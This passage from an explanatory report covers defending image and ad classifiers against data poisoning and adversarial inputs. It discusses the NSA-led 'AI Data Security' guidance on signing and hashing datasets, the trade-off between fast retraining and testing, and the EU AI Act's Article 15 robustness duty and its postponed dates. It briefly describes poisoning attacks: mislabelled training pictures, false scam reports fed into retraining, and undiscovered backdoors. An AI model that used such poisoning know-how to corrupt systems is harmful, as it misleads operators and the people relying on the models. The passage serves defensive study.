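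The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The report recommends that organisations check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, then sign it digitally. They should record later changes in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, and whoever makes a change should sign it. Cryptographic hashes reveal any alteration during storage or transfer, even to a single label.

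These records would stop some of the attacks described earlier. If a satellite operator signs each picture as soon as it arrives, adding computed fog to the file later will invalidate the signature. But records can't show that a picture or label was true to begin with. The operator can correctly sign a photograph of an inflatable decoy aircraft. The employee who labelled 200 bombers "no aircraft" can also sign his false labels, and the hashes will confirm that nobody has altered them.

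The ledger of who labelled which pictures becomes useful once somebody discovers an unreliable labeller. If it shows that he labelled 2,000 of the 20,200 training pictures, his employer can recheck those 2,000 instead of the whole set. The employer can also identify the models trained on his labels and retrain them.

Buyers of finished models have less information to rely on. The NSA guidance advises them to seek a formal certificate that the supplier's systems contain no data known to be compromised. A supplier could honestly sign that certificate for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

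### Relabelling and retraining

When attackers change their methods, the operator needs new labelled examples and an updated model. Discussing tyres placed on aircraft, Moore complained that this takes too long. Ad platforms have an advantage over armies here because they see new ads and complaints every day.

But careful checking delays updates. The NSA guidance calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for protecting this material as carefully as the original training data. Suppose scammers change their method every ten days. A team that spends three days on relabelling and retraining and four on testing has an up-to-date model 30% of the time. Without the tests, it would be up to date 70% of the time, but it might release a model that somebody had poisoned. For example, a trader could report a rival's honest ads as scams, and a model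 retrained on unchecked reports would start rejecting those ads.

The team can reduce the conflict by acting before the new model is ready. It can block a known picture or web address immediately, or send anything that resembles the new method to a human reviewer. It can also keep the previous model to return to if the update goes wrong. The team needs to test every update against old attacks too, because a classifier trained mainly on this month's scams may get worse at recognising last year's, which scammers can reuse without any new work.

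### The robustness duty in EU law

NIST and NSA offer guidance, whereas the EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning and adversarial examples. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. This is close to Goodfellow's broad definition, so it could cover a disguise as well as an invisible change to a photograph.

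Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks and specifies no test. It calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and requires measures that suit the circumstances and risks. A provider could therefore argue that protecting a particular camera against patterned shirts was too costly, and a regulator would have to judge whether that was reasonable.

The article also says that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backups. Backups help most against independent faults. A second copy of a classifier can take over if a server fails. But a crafted input that misleads one copy will mislead the other, so redundancy against attackers needs a different kind of check.

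These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Article 15 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Annex III systems include AI used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

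Annex III covers remote biometric identification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* shows, so a police camera that compares passers-by with a watch list will have to meet the duty in Article 15. Military and intelligence systems may be exempt, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses it. A company that analyses satellite images only for an army is therefore outside the Act. If it sold the same detector to a police force, the detector would no longer be used exclusively for those purposes, but Article 15 would apply only if the police use fell under Annex III or Annex I.

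Ad review is not among the eight areas summarised in INNOQ's *Annex III*, which range from biometrics and education to migration and justice. Most ad profiling is also outside them, although software for placing targeted job advertisements comes under employment. The Act says that an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, but this clause, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, applies only to systems that Annex III already covers.

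The European Commission gives face recognition that searches a broadcaster's archive for public figures as an example of a high-risk system, so Article 15 will require such a system to resist crafted inputs. The article generally sets no such requirement for the software that decides whether a fake investment offer reaches millions of people. Platforms still face other scrutiny over scam ads. In 2025 the Commission formally asked Meta how it manages the risks from these ads, and a spokesman told Reuters there were doubts about whether the company was complying with its obligations.
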